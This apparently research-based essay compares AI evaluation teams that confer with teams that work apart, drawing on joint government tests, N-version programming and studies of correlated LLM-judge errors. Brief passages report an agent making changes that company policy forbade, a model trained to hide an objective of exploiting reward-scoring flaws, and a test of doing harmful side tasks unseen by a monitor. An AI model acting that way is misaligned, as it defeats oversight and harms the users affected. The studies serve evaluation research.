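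The Network acted on this feedback in its third exercise, on AI agents, which it published in July 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore moved the judges' verdicts out of the main grading sheet so that they wouldn't influence the reviewers, who could still consult them. Reviewers then disagreed with the judges more often than before, on about 23% of tasks for one judge model and 28% for the other. The increase would fit with the verdicts having swayed reviewers earlier, but it might have nothing to do with the new sheet, because the reviewers now had to grade long records of an agent's actions instead of single answers, and the judges were different models.

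Singapore again ran the main tests in the half of the exercise that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. France and Korea ran variations with other models or settings, and Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's grading of the English answers. This check was new, and it was more informative than dividing the languages among the members because two institutes graded the same answers.

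The cybersecurity half came closest to having several teams test the same thing. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office all ran the models, as the European Commission noted in *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). They started with the same two benchmarks (119 tasks in total), ten attempts at each task, up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt and the same basic tools. Each team then changed some of the settings, such as the temperature (how random the model's output is), the prompt, the token limit or the tools. The teams could check that their set-ups matched by comparing results from the shared settings, and could learn more from the variations than one team would have.

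Most of the changes made little difference. For example, doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* cautions that this may not hold for more capable models. In UK AISI's later network-attack test, a bigger token budget produced large gains, which suggests the caution was justified.

Using a common baseline couldn't protect the teams from faults in the tasks. The models ran into bugs in the practice environment, such as missing or incorrect files, on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, but UK AISI thinks the bugs may have lowered the scores. The teams found the bugs by reading transcripts, not by comparing scores.

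The institutes also divided up the analysis to save effort, with Kenya, Canada and South Korea joining in. So although the findings have nine participants as joint authors, often only one or two of them produced a given result. Joint authorship doesn't guarantee that anyone catches errors, either. Seah and colleagues found that Model E got worse at higher temperatures and Model F was barely affected, whereas UK AISI's summary reports the opposite. Somebody probably swapped the labels, but readers can't easily check this because the models are anonymous.

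### Separate tests with a joint interpretation

US AISI and UK AISI each ran their own tests on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024, but they worked together on the methods and on interpreting the findings. They gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release and later published a single report with separate sections for each institute's methods and results.

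The US and UK teams mostly used different tasks. In cybersecurity, the US team used Cybench, a public benchmark, while the UK team used a mix of public and private tasks. Where the tasks don't overlap, a broken task or leaked answer affects only one team's findings. But a difference in scores is hard to interpret, because the different tasks might account for all of it.

The institutes still shared some choices that could push both sets of results in the same direction. Both worked within the same short period of access and spent far less on running the model than it would have cost to pay a person to do the tasks. They warned that this low spending might have led them to underestimate what the model could do. Adding a second institute with the same budget constraint doesn't correct any such underestimate.

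They did the same for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, with what US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* calls "separate but complementary tests". They compared o1 with several earlier models:

| Test | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cybersecurity tasks | 45% | 35% |
| UK: "apprentice" level cybersecurity tasks | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine learning models | 48% | 49% |
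| UK: software engineering | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 57% | 58% |

The two institutes got opposite results on cybersecurity. With 40 tasks, a score of 45% has a standard error of about 8 points, so some of the difference may be luck. The results also depend on the choice of tasks. On the US test, o1 solved three cryptography problems that none of the comparison models could solve, and it would have scored lower on a collection with less cryptography.

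The institutes jointly concluded that o1 was largely on a par with the comparison models, with some extra ability in cryptography. Because they also published their separate results, readers can dispute that conclusion, for example by pointing to the software engineering result of 50% against 67%. Readers can also see that the institutes' cybersecurity results disagreed, which they could not have learned from the joint conclusion alone. But because the institutes interpreted the findings together, we can't tell whether each would have reached the same conclusion independently.

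The version of o1 that they tested also had trouble using tools and formatting its output. Both institutes adjusted their harnesses to compensate, and noted that a better-optimised version might do better on many of the tests. Any other team testing the same version would have run into the same problems.

Readers have even less to compare in biology, because the UK institute didn't publish its findings for either model and only the US results are public. The UK may have good security reasons for this, but the public can't count its work as a second opinion on biology, even if the two institutes compared findings in private.

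### Exchanging results before publication

When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in June and early July 2025, most of the tests measured what the models tend to do, such as whether they help with misuse or flatter users. At least one of Anthropic's tests also measured a capability, namely whether a model could carry out a harmful side task without a monitoring model detecting it.

Anthropic and OpenAI each relaxed some of their safety filters so that the other's tests could run. They exchanged results before publication to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings about how to use either company's models, according to Anthropic's *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025). The companies then released separate reports on 27 August 2025.

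This arrangement kept the testing mostly separate while letting each company spot mistakes about its own models. It also let each company see a competitor's criticism in advance. Readers can't tell from the exchange or the finished reports whether anyone softened a finding as a result. One way to find out would be to save a copy of each report before the exchange and publish any later changes.

Seeing results late doesn't help much with problems in the harness. Anthropic ran many of its tests in a harness built for its own Claude models, where models had to type out their tool requests as ordinary text. OpenAI's models were used to a different format, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with the tools in about 6% of all transcripts. In the test of hidden side tasks, Anthropic's harness used the normal tool format but didn't keep the models' private reasoning from one turn to the next. Claude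 did much better than OpenAI's models on this test, and Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to how capable the models were in that imperfect set-up. If the companies had exchanged harness code early, OpenAI's engineers could probably have helped fix these problems. Each company could still have chosen its own tests and reached its own conclusions.

Anthropic found the exercise useful but expected such close coordination to remain a small part of its safety testing. It takes a lot of organising and often requires expertise in using another company's models. Bowman and colleagues suggest that publishing test materials could be easier to scale, since other developers and outside evaluators can then use them as they see fit. This would spread good tests more widely, but if everyone adopts the same tests, any faults in them will affect everyone's results.

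The governments' Network has since moved further towards common methods. According to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, its members met in San Diego in early December 2025, agreed to work more closely on the science of evaluation and confirmed the new name and mandate. The best-practice guide followed in 2026. Neither step requires several institutes to test the same model in different ways.

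### Teams that worked apart, and the missing experiment

One exercise kept the teams apart and had a known right answer. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the systems that score a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it. The fourth team, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

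This was an audit of what a model tends to do, so it gives little evidence of how accurately teams measure capabilities. It shows that the organisers of such a game can score each team against the truth, which wasn't possible in most of the other exercises. The three successes shouldn't count as fully independent discoveries, because those teams could all examine the same training data and might have found the same clues. The fourth team's failure probably has more to do with access than with skill or separation.

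None of the teams conferred, so the game can't show whether conferring would have helped. No one appears to have published a controlled experiment comparing AI evaluation teams that confer with teams that work apart. The pilot comes closest to a before-and-after comparison, but only one score changed, and all three teams had already been meeting every week.

The field's small size is one likely reason for the gap. Suppose that half of the separate teams would find a hidden capability and that conferring would raise this to three quarters, a very large effect. An experiment would need about 55 teams in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, and more if the conferring teams succeeded or failed together. The few dozen organisations in the field could not easily supply that many teams, although one organisation could form several small teams,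 and each team could examine several models.

For now, then, most of the experimental evidence has to come from other people who judge difficult evidence, such as researchers, forecasters and doctors. The documented cases in AI evaluation compare as follows:

| Case | What the teams shared | When they shared it | How the results appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network pilot, November 2024 | Notes on methods; then code, logs and transcripts | Methods during testing; code and logs after the first scores | One report with each institute's scores |
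| US–UK test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | Advice on methods and interpretation | Before publication | One report with separate sections |
| US–UK test of o1, 2024 | A joint interpretation of mostly different tests | Before publication | One report with separate results and a joint conclusion |
| Network language and cybersecurity tests, February 2025 | Tasks, translations, prompts and grading guides; reviewers also saw the automated verdicts | From the start | Joint reports, mostly based on one institute's runs |
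| Network agent tests, July 2025 | Tasks, baseline settings and grading guides; automated verdicts on a separate sheet | From the start | Joint report |
| Anthropic–OpenAI exchange, 2025 | Results | After testing, before publication | Separate reports on the same day |
| Auditing game, 2025 | Nothing during the investigation | – | One paper with each team's outcome |

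## Do teams that never confer reach independent conclusions?

Since nobody has compared AI evaluation teams directly, the best evidence on whether separate teams make independent errors comes from a software experiment of the 1980s. Engineers hoped to make critical software safer through N-version programming, in which several programmers write the same program without conferring. A computer runs all the versions on each input and uses the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, any two versions should both fail on only one input in a million. Some advocates therefore thought each version would need less testing than a single program. The slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 already relied on a pair of programs that checked each other.

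### Twenty-seven programs written apart

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students could consult any reference books, but not each other. They emailed questions about the specification, and if a question exposed a general flaw, everyone got the answer.

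Each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set of tests for each program, because a common set might have filtered out the faults the programs shared. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a "gold" program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from the gold program's.

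To test for independence, they started from each program's own failure rate, p₁ to p₂₇. If failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on a given input is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇). The chance that exactly one fails follows from the same rates, and what remains is the chance of a coincident failure:

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)

If the programs had failed independently, their measured failure rates would have produced about 126 coincident failures in a million inputs. The actual number was 1,255, which is about 100 standard deviations higher. A difference of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

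Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. A shared classroom cannot explain the result either. One Virginia program failed on 2,297 inputs and one California program failed on 936. They failed together on 325 inputs, whereas independent failures would have overlapped on about two.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle between them was zero, forgetting that it could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, and the students named similar parts as the hardest. Knight and Leveson also suggest that testing removes individual slips more easily than common misconceptions, so the faults that remain are more likely to be shared.

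However, programs with the same fault didn't always fail together. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, but this made two or more programs fail on the same input only eight times. Many of the failures that programs did share came from faults that looked unrelated, in different parts of the code. Similarly, two evaluation teams could compare their code, find no bug in common, and still both be wrong about the same model.

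### Objections to the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students blamed the result on casual classroom work. They said the program was too small, the testing inadequate and the rules for keeping programmers apart too weak. They also said their own experiments had come out differently.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered their critics that they had used the same isolation rules as UCLA, and that some of their programmers were also 3,000 miles apart. They added that the UCLA group had counted identical faults but never tested whether failures coincided. Most convincingly, a NASA-led group that included one of the critics later examined 20 programs from four universities. It used a development method close to the one the critics favoured, and it also rejected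 the assumption that failures are independent.

All of these experiments used students, so the objection about them has some force. Knight and Leveson reply that professionals' errors might well be more alike than students' errors. This is plausible, but they had no data on it.

Combining separate versions still reduced failures. On average, a single program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, while a majority vote among three programs failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the vote would have failed on only about one.

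*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Programs from different agents often contained the same geometrical mistake of calculating the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

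Taking the majority vote of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of this gain came from outvoting a single bad program that failed on 10,469 inputs. Without that program, the average before voting would have been about 173. Voting couldn't help when two of the three programs had the same fault, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

These results apply to AI evaluation only by analogy, because evaluators have to interpret evidence, while a program's output is either right or wrong. But the main explanation probably applies to both, since a capability that is hard for one team to elicit is likely to be hard for the others too. Independence would also be hard to verify. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence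 for software that must almost never fail. Evaluation teams have far fewer than a million test cases, and they rarely learn the right answer.

### What separate AI evaluation teams have in common

Knight and Leveson's students shared a specification and 15 worked examples. AI evaluation teams that never speak to each other may share a good deal more:

| What the teams share | How it could mislead all of them |
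|---|---|
| Public benchmarks | A wrong answer key lowers every team's score, and leaked answers raise every team's score |
| Harness | A parser that misses correct answers makes the model look weaker to everyone who uses it |
| Judge model | If the model that marks the answers accepts a certain kind of failure, every team counts it as a success |
| Information from the developer | All the teams follow the same advice on prompting and miss an approach that the developer never considered |
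| Access limits | A few days of access, or a version that handles tools badly, hides a capability from everyone |
| Staff training | People who learned from the same papers and colleagues look for the same threats |

Keeping the teams apart removes none of these causes, but the evidence for them is uneven. The joint government exercises documented faulty tasks and a faulty parser, and both institutes that tested OpenAI's o1 had trouble with the same version of the model. The effect of common training is harder to establish. In the 1986 experiment, the failures of a program written by someone with more than ten years of professional experience coincided with those of a program written by a student with none, so recruiting people with different backgrounds may help less than hoped.

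A team can take on several of these causes at once by using convenient tools. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested how 24 models behave under pressure. They generated many of their scenarios with two open-source tools, Bloom and Petri, and relied mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 to score the results. They checked the judge against people, and the two sets of scores correlated well (0.84). But people and judge agreed very little about which specific bad behaviours had occurred. A second team could pick the same tools and judge without ever contacting the first, and it would inherit whatever faults they have. (This benchmark measures tendencies, but capability evaluators use AI judges too.)

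### Different AI judges, similar mistakes

Using different judge models may not make teams' conclusions independent, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. In a second collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs of accurate models, even when they were from different companies.

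The comparison with random choice probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even very different models would pick the same wrong answer more often than chance. If the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. Still, a team that relied on these models would repeat their mistakes, whatever caused them.

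Kim and colleagues also used some of the models as judges, with each judge's own answers as the key. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They underrated stronger models because they marked right answers wrong when their own answers differed. Underrating is more worrying for a capability evaluation because a new model that is better than every available judge could look weaker than it is to all the teams at once. Giving the judge a reliable marking guide should help, provided someone is able to write one.

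Picking a judge from another company doesn't help much either. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Pairing a leading judge with a small open one lowered the correlation to 0.07, but the small judges were right only about two thirds of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and a separate class of judges called decision models. The data couldn't show whether the cause was shared training, overly literal reading or unstated conventions in the marking.

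When judges differ, the choice of judge can change the finding. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, cut the second half of the user's last message from 50 medical conversations and checked whether four models noticed that information was missing. Judges from four companies marked the same answers. Which model looked most cautious depended on whether GPT-5.5 marked its own answers. In a sample that two independent clinicians also marked, the judges approved between 66% and 84% of answers and the clinicians approved 52% and 70%, so it isn't clear that the judges were too lenient. Two teams using different judges from this group might have disagreed, which would at least have warned readers that the choice of judge affected the result.

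Two teams that use the same judge model could make the same errors, and comparing their results would not reveal those errors. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) recorded 2,160 episodes in which AI agents handled requests from airline and shop customers. When a judge model read the same episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But its verdicts matched the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final state of the customer database with the correct one, only 56.2% of the time.

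Some of this gap exists because the two methods look at different things, so a low figure doesn't by itself prove the judge wrong. Clearer evidence comes from 11 episodes in which, according to human reviewers, the agent made a change that the company's policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking. The original judge passed at least 10 of them, even when it could read the policy. A stronger judge passed 6 without the policy. When given the policy, it caught all 11 but also rejected most of the correct episodes. A simple rule also caught all 11 by checking whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one had happened. This rule requires knowing what each task called for, which a benchmark records but a real customer service desk usually doesn't. Two teams relying on the original judge would have agreed almost perfectly and missed nearly every forbidden change.

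### Many teams with the same data

Separate teams can share errors, but they can also disagree a great deal. In a 2020 study by Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues, 70 teams analysed the same brain scans. The scans came from 108 people making decisions about risk, and each team answered nine yes-or-no questions about activity in particular brain regions (*Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*). No two teams prepared the data in the same way, according to the review *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*.

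For most of the questions, *The Failure of Blobology*, a critical commentary, gives the share of teams that appear to have answered yes. The share was 84% for one question and 6% for at least two others, so the teams largely agreed on these. But for five questions it was roughly 22% to 37%, so a reader who consulted one team at random would have had a substantial chance of getting the minority answer. According to the commentary, the yes-or-no format was itself a source of disagreement. A verdict on a capability threshold has the same drawback, since two nearly identical scores can fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

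In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the same international survey data and asked each to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The estimated effects ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The teams submitted 89 conclusions (some gave more than one), 23 of which supported the hypothesis.

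To explain the differences, Breznau and colleagues recorded every step of each team's work and measured the researchers' expertise and prior beliefs, yet the teams' choices in designing their tests explained "very little" of the variation. They report that earlier studies of this kind, including the brain-imaging one, also had little success explaining variation by factors such as the choice of software. This suggests that comparing lists of settings may not be enough to understand why two evaluations differ. The differences may come from small decisions that nobody wrote down, or from combinations of them.

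But not all of the spread was error. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams were testing several hypotheses, because they could choose among different measures of immigration and six measures of support, from pensions to housing. A person could want better pensions and less spending on the unemployed without contradiction. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, respond that they meant to reproduce a common situation in social science, where researchers start with a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable. Both points apply to AI evaluation. If a developer asks several teams whether its model is "dangerous at hacking", some of their disagreement will arise because the question can be interpreted in different ways.

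Separate analyses can also agree. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, a 2025 study of a brain-imaging method that uses light, had 38 groups and individuals analyse the same data. At least 80% of them agreed on five of seven hypotheses. They mostly reached the expected answer where earlier research was strong, but where it was weaker they tended to reject hypotheses that were expected to hold. Agreement can therefore reflect clear data, but shared expectations or weaknesses in method could also produce it.

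### Why comparing teams can't reveal a shared error

Suppose that teams A and B each estimate a model's time horizon. Each estimate is the sum of the truth, an error that both teams share and an error of the team's own. Subtracting one from the other gives:

(truth + shared error + A's own error) − (truth + shared error + B's own error) = A's own error − B's own error

An error shared by all the teams cancels out when their results are compared, so the differences between results contain no information about it. If three teams report 4, 5 and 6 hours, the true figure might be 5, or it might be 10 if all three used a harness that cuts off long tasks.

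The wide spread of results in Breznau and colleagues' study shows that the 73 teams made large individual errors, answered different questions, or both. Neither a wide spread nor close agreement would show that the teams' shared error was small, because they all used the same surveys, and a badly worded question could have pushed every result in the same direction.

Knight and Leveson could count coincident failures only because they had a gold program to compare with. Some advocates of N-version programming had proposed running two versions on many inputs without a gold program and assuming the output was correct whenever the two agreed. This would have missed every input on which both gave the same wrong answer. AI evaluators usually have no equivalent of a gold program, because nobody knows for certain what a new model can do.

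Teams can partly get around this problem by testing their methods on a model whose abilities they already know, or by repeating some of the work without the suspected cause of error, for example by using another harness or having people mark a sample of the answers. Human reviewers uncovered the lenient judge in the governments' multilingual tests this way. But changing one part of the work exposes only the errors that come from that part, so someone has to suspect the right source first.

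## What does hearing another team's view first do to a team's judgement?

Keeping teams apart doesn't remove errors they share, but it stops one team's mistake from spreading to the next. Mistakes can spread through anchoring, information cascades or groupthink, and each depends on a different kind of input from the other team.

Anchoring happens when a figure or verdict that people see first pulls their later estimate toward it. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described it in 1974 as a failure to adjust far enough from a starting value. The starting value can be irrelevant to the question, or it can be the person's own half-finished calculation. If a team's own runs suggest that a model has a time horizon of 10 hours, but the team has already heard another team's figure of 4 hours, it might report 7 hours, even if it has no reason to trust the other team's figure.

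In an information cascade, later teams ignore their own evidence and follow earlier teams' verdicts. This is rational and involves no bias, because the later teams sensibly guess that the earlier ones had evidence for what they reported.

Groupthink occurs when members of a cohesive group suppress their doubts because they want agreement. It depends on the members' relationships with one another. A member who can guess which verdict the others want may keep her doubts to herself even before anyone has stated one.

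| Mechanism | Does it need the other team's conclusion? | What do the other team's reasons do? | Does it need a relationship between the teams? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Yes, or some other starting figure | It works without them, and may persist when they are known | No |
| Information cascade | Yes | Seeing the evidence prevents it | No |
| Groupthink | No, a guess at it is enough | Members may hold back the reasons that count against the group's view | Yes |

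### How a cascade forms

The economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* that a cascade can mislead even people who reason perfectly. In one of their examples, a journal referee learns that another journal has already rejected the paper, which makes him more inclined to reject it too. A second rejection would then influence the next referee even more.

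The same thing could happen to evaluation teams that report in turn on whether a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose that, before any evidence comes in, the model is equally likely to have crossed the threshold or not, and that each team's own evidence points to the right answer 70% of the time, with independent errors. Each team sees the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them. It reports whichever answer is more probable given those verdicts and its own evidence, and if both are equally probable, it follows its own evidence.

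Team 1 reports what its evidence shows. If team 2's evidence agrees, team 2 reports the same answer. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and team 2 reports what its own evidence shows. Either way, anyone who reads team 2's report can tell what its evidence was.

If the first two reports agree, team 3 repeats their conclusion whatever its own tests found. Each piece of evidence shifts the odds by a factor of 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, so two reports of "no crossing" against team 3's own evidence of a crossing leave odds of 7 to 3 that there was no crossing. Team 3's report therefore gives team 4 no new evidence, and team 4 and every later team reason in the same way.

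If the first two reports disagree, they cancel out and team 3 starts afresh, just like team 1. For any such pair of teams, the chance that both are right is 0.49, the chance that both are wrong is 0.09, and the chance that they disagree is 0.42. The chance w that the sequence settles on the wrong answer is therefore:

w = 0.09 + 0.42 × w, which gives w = 0.09/0.58 ≈ 15.5%

A majority vote of 11 separate teams would be wrong only about 8% of the time, and a majority vote of five would be wrong 16% of the time. Even an unlimited number of teams reporting in sequence does barely better than the five separate teams. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that a team chooses at random when the evidence is evenly balanced, which makes the second report less informative and raises the chance of a wrong cascade to about 25%.

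Joining the cascade doesn't make any individual team less accurate. A team late in the queue is right 84.5% of the time, compared with 70% if it had relied on its own tests. But the cascade can make people who read the reports far too confident. With 11 teams in the queue, there is a 58% chance that all 11 give the same verdict. A reader who assumed they had reached it independently would put the odds that they were right at about 11,000 to 1. The true odds are about 5 to 1, because only the first two reports provide any evidence.

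### Why hidden evidence matters

A cascade can't last if teams see the evidence behind each verdict. Suppose the model really has crossed the threshold, but the first two teams are unlucky:

| Team | Its own evidence | Its report if it sees only earlier verdicts | Its report if it sees earlier evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No crossing | No crossing | No crossing |
| 2 | No crossing | No crossing | No crossing |
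| 3 | Crossing | No crossing | No crossing |
| 4 | Crossing | No crossing | Crossing |
| 5 | Crossing | No crossing | Crossing |

When teams see only earlier verdicts, every later team repeats the mistake. If they see the evidence instead, team 3 still reports "no crossing", but later teams can see that its own evidence pointed to a crossing. Team 4 finds the evidence tied at two against two and follows its own, and team 5 finds a majority for a crossing. The eleventh team is in effect taking a majority vote over 11 pieces of evidence, so it will be wrong about 8% of the time, as often as a majority vote of 11 teams working separately.

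In this model, hearing from other teams does lasting harm only when a team hears their verdicts without their evidence. Team 3 could prevent this by adding one sentence to say that its own tests pointed to a crossing and that it deferred to the earlier teams. Reporting a probability would also help. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a result by Lee that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions instead of just two, they generally converge on the right one. If the earlier teams' evidence alone would justify 84% and the next team reports 70%, other teams can infer that its own evidence pointed the other way.

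Cascades are also fragile because so little evidence supports them. In the coin-toss version, a single public test result slightly weaker than one team's own evidence can make the next team consult its own results again.

The order of reporting matters too. If the most accurate team reports first, everyone else follows it immediately. Suppose a developer's internal evaluation is right 75% of the time and each outside team's is right 70% of the time. An outside team with contrary evidence will still side with the developer, and so will all the others, so the whole group will be wrong 25% of the time. Later teams would be better off if the developer were slightly less accurate than they are, because the second team would then use its own evidence. This is a problem for AI evaluation, because the developer knows its model best and normally has the first results. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest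 that it may be better for the least accurate team to report first, or for the first few verdicts to stay hidden for a while.

Real evaluation teams differ from the theoretical model because they rarely report one at a time in a fixed order, and they usually publish more than a yes or no. Their errors are also correlated, and pooling their evidence can't remove an error they all share.

Correlated errors would be a particular problem for a panel of AI judges that see each other's verdicts. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.42 among leading judges. At that level, two judges that were each right 70% of the time would both be wrong about 18% of the time, compared with 9% if their errors were independent. When they agreed, they would be wrong about 24% of the time, and a third judge that deferred to them would add no information.

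Deference is easier to test in an AI judge than in a person, because the same AI judge can mark the same transcript afresh under different conditions. An experimenter could show it no earlier verdict, a correct one or a wrong one, and then repeat the test with the reasons for the earlier verdict included. If a judge as consistent as the one in Im's study often changed its verdict after seeing another judge's, the other judge's verdict would be the likely cause.

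### What people do when they see others' answers

The cascade model assumes perfect reasoning, which people don't achieve. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested how 144 students in Zurich responded to each other's estimates. The students were split into 12 groups of 12 and estimated six quantities, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006 (198). They answered each question five times in a row.

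Between rounds, the students saw either nothing, the average of the group's latest answers, or every member's answers from all earlier rounds. Each group answered two questions under each of these three conditions, which gave 24 sets of results per condition. The students sat in separate cubicles, could not talk, and earned money only for being close to the truth. This ruled out most social pressure, so any influence probably came mainly from the figures.

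The students who saw other people's answers converged, but their groups' collective error did not fall significantly. They also became more confident than the students who saw nothing. (Lorenz and colleagues measured the errors on a logarithmic scale, because most guesses were low and a few were enormous.)

This doesn't mean that the individual students gained nothing. The average squared error of a group's members can always be split into two parts:

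average individual error = error of the group's average + spread of the answers around that average

If the spread of estimates shrinks while the error of the group's average stays the same, individual estimates must on average have moved closer to the truth. Farrell, a critic, pointed out that they had. *Reply to Farrell* (2011) argues that such improvement can coexist with "collective tunnel vision". It adds that the students stated their confidence before they learned their rewards, so the rise in confidence wasn't a response to success. Individuals also improved in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, where the median error in one of the games fell from 11.9 to 9.8 over three rounds.

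As in a cascade, seeing other answers can help the person who sees them without helping someone who reads all the answers. Suppose four teams estimate a time horizon at 3, 5, 8 and 12 hours, and the truth is 11. After seeing each other's figures, they revise them to 6, 7, 7 and 8. The typical team is now slightly closer to the truth, but the average is still 7 and the range no longer includes the right answer. A regulator who used the range as a rough measure of uncertainty would have done better with the original figures. Lorenz and colleagues similarly found that the truth tended to lie nearer the edge of the group's range once students had seen each other's answers.

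Whether seeing other answers also improves the group's average seems to depend on people's first guesses. For the murder question, the mean first guess was 838, but a typical guess was about 170. Students who saw such a high average would tend to raise their estimates, which happened to move them towards the truth. On a different question, the same upward shift could have moved them away from it. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four sets of experiments with 2,885 people. They found that the effect depended on the combination of how the initial estimates were distributed and how centralised the group's communication was.

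These results probably overstate how much an evaluation team would move. The students had only vague general knowledge, while a team has its own test results to defend. Lorenz and colleagues found milder effects on easier questions and among more confident people. The students also didn't exchange reasons, so the experiment is evidence about sharing figures, not the work behind them.

### The second reader of a mammogram

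Breast cancer screening is a closer parallel to a second evaluation, because experts examine the evidence themselves and a wrong answer has consequences. In many programmes, two people read each mammogram, and the second sometimes knows what the first decided.

Klompenhouwer and colleagues compared the two arrangements in a screening programme in 2015. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, which reviews the evidence, found no other study that directly compared them with statistical tests. The results were:

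| | Second reader didn't know the first decision | Second reader knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 83.1% | 75.5% |
| Women called back for more tests | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 screens | 1.5 | 2.1 |

Blinding the second reader reduced the number of cancers the programme missed but led to about four more false alarms per 1,000 screens. The study found no difference in the rate of cancers detected, but the sensitivity and the missed cancers together imply rates of roughly 7.4 and 6.5 per 1,000, so there was probably a difference too small to be statistically significant.

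This fits the idea that a second reader is less likely to report something if they know a colleague saw nothing. It can't show whether the cause is anchoring, a less careful search or reasonable trust in the colleague.

Part of the benefit also came from the programme's rule of calling back every woman the readers disagreed about, so a second reader who deferred to the first prevented a call-back. The result doesn't carry over directly to programmes where a third reader settles disagreements. When researchers retrospectively added a third reader to the same comparison, blinded reading found 6.8 cancers per 1,000 screens with 2.2% of women called back, while unblinded reading found 6.3 with 2.3% called back. Blinded reading looks better on both measures, but nobody tested the difference directly.

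The evidence on mammograms applies best when a second evaluation team is looking for dangerous capabilities that the first team missed. If the team hears that the model failed every hacking task, it may stop trying sooner. A developer that treats any team's confirmed success as decisive is like a screening programme that calls back every disputed case, so it has the most to gain from a team that hasn't heard the earlier verdict. The evidence is less useful for deciding whether teams should share a bug fix, since the first reader's decision gives the second no information about how to read the image.

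Asking people to ignore a verdict they can see may not keep their judgement independent. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, an earlier Dutch study, lists possible influence from the first reader's opinion as a limitation, even though second readers aimed not to look at it before deciding.

### Reviewers who have already made up their minds

Two randomised trials in academic peer review tested for undue influence and found none. In both, the reviewers had formed their own opinions before they received the new information.

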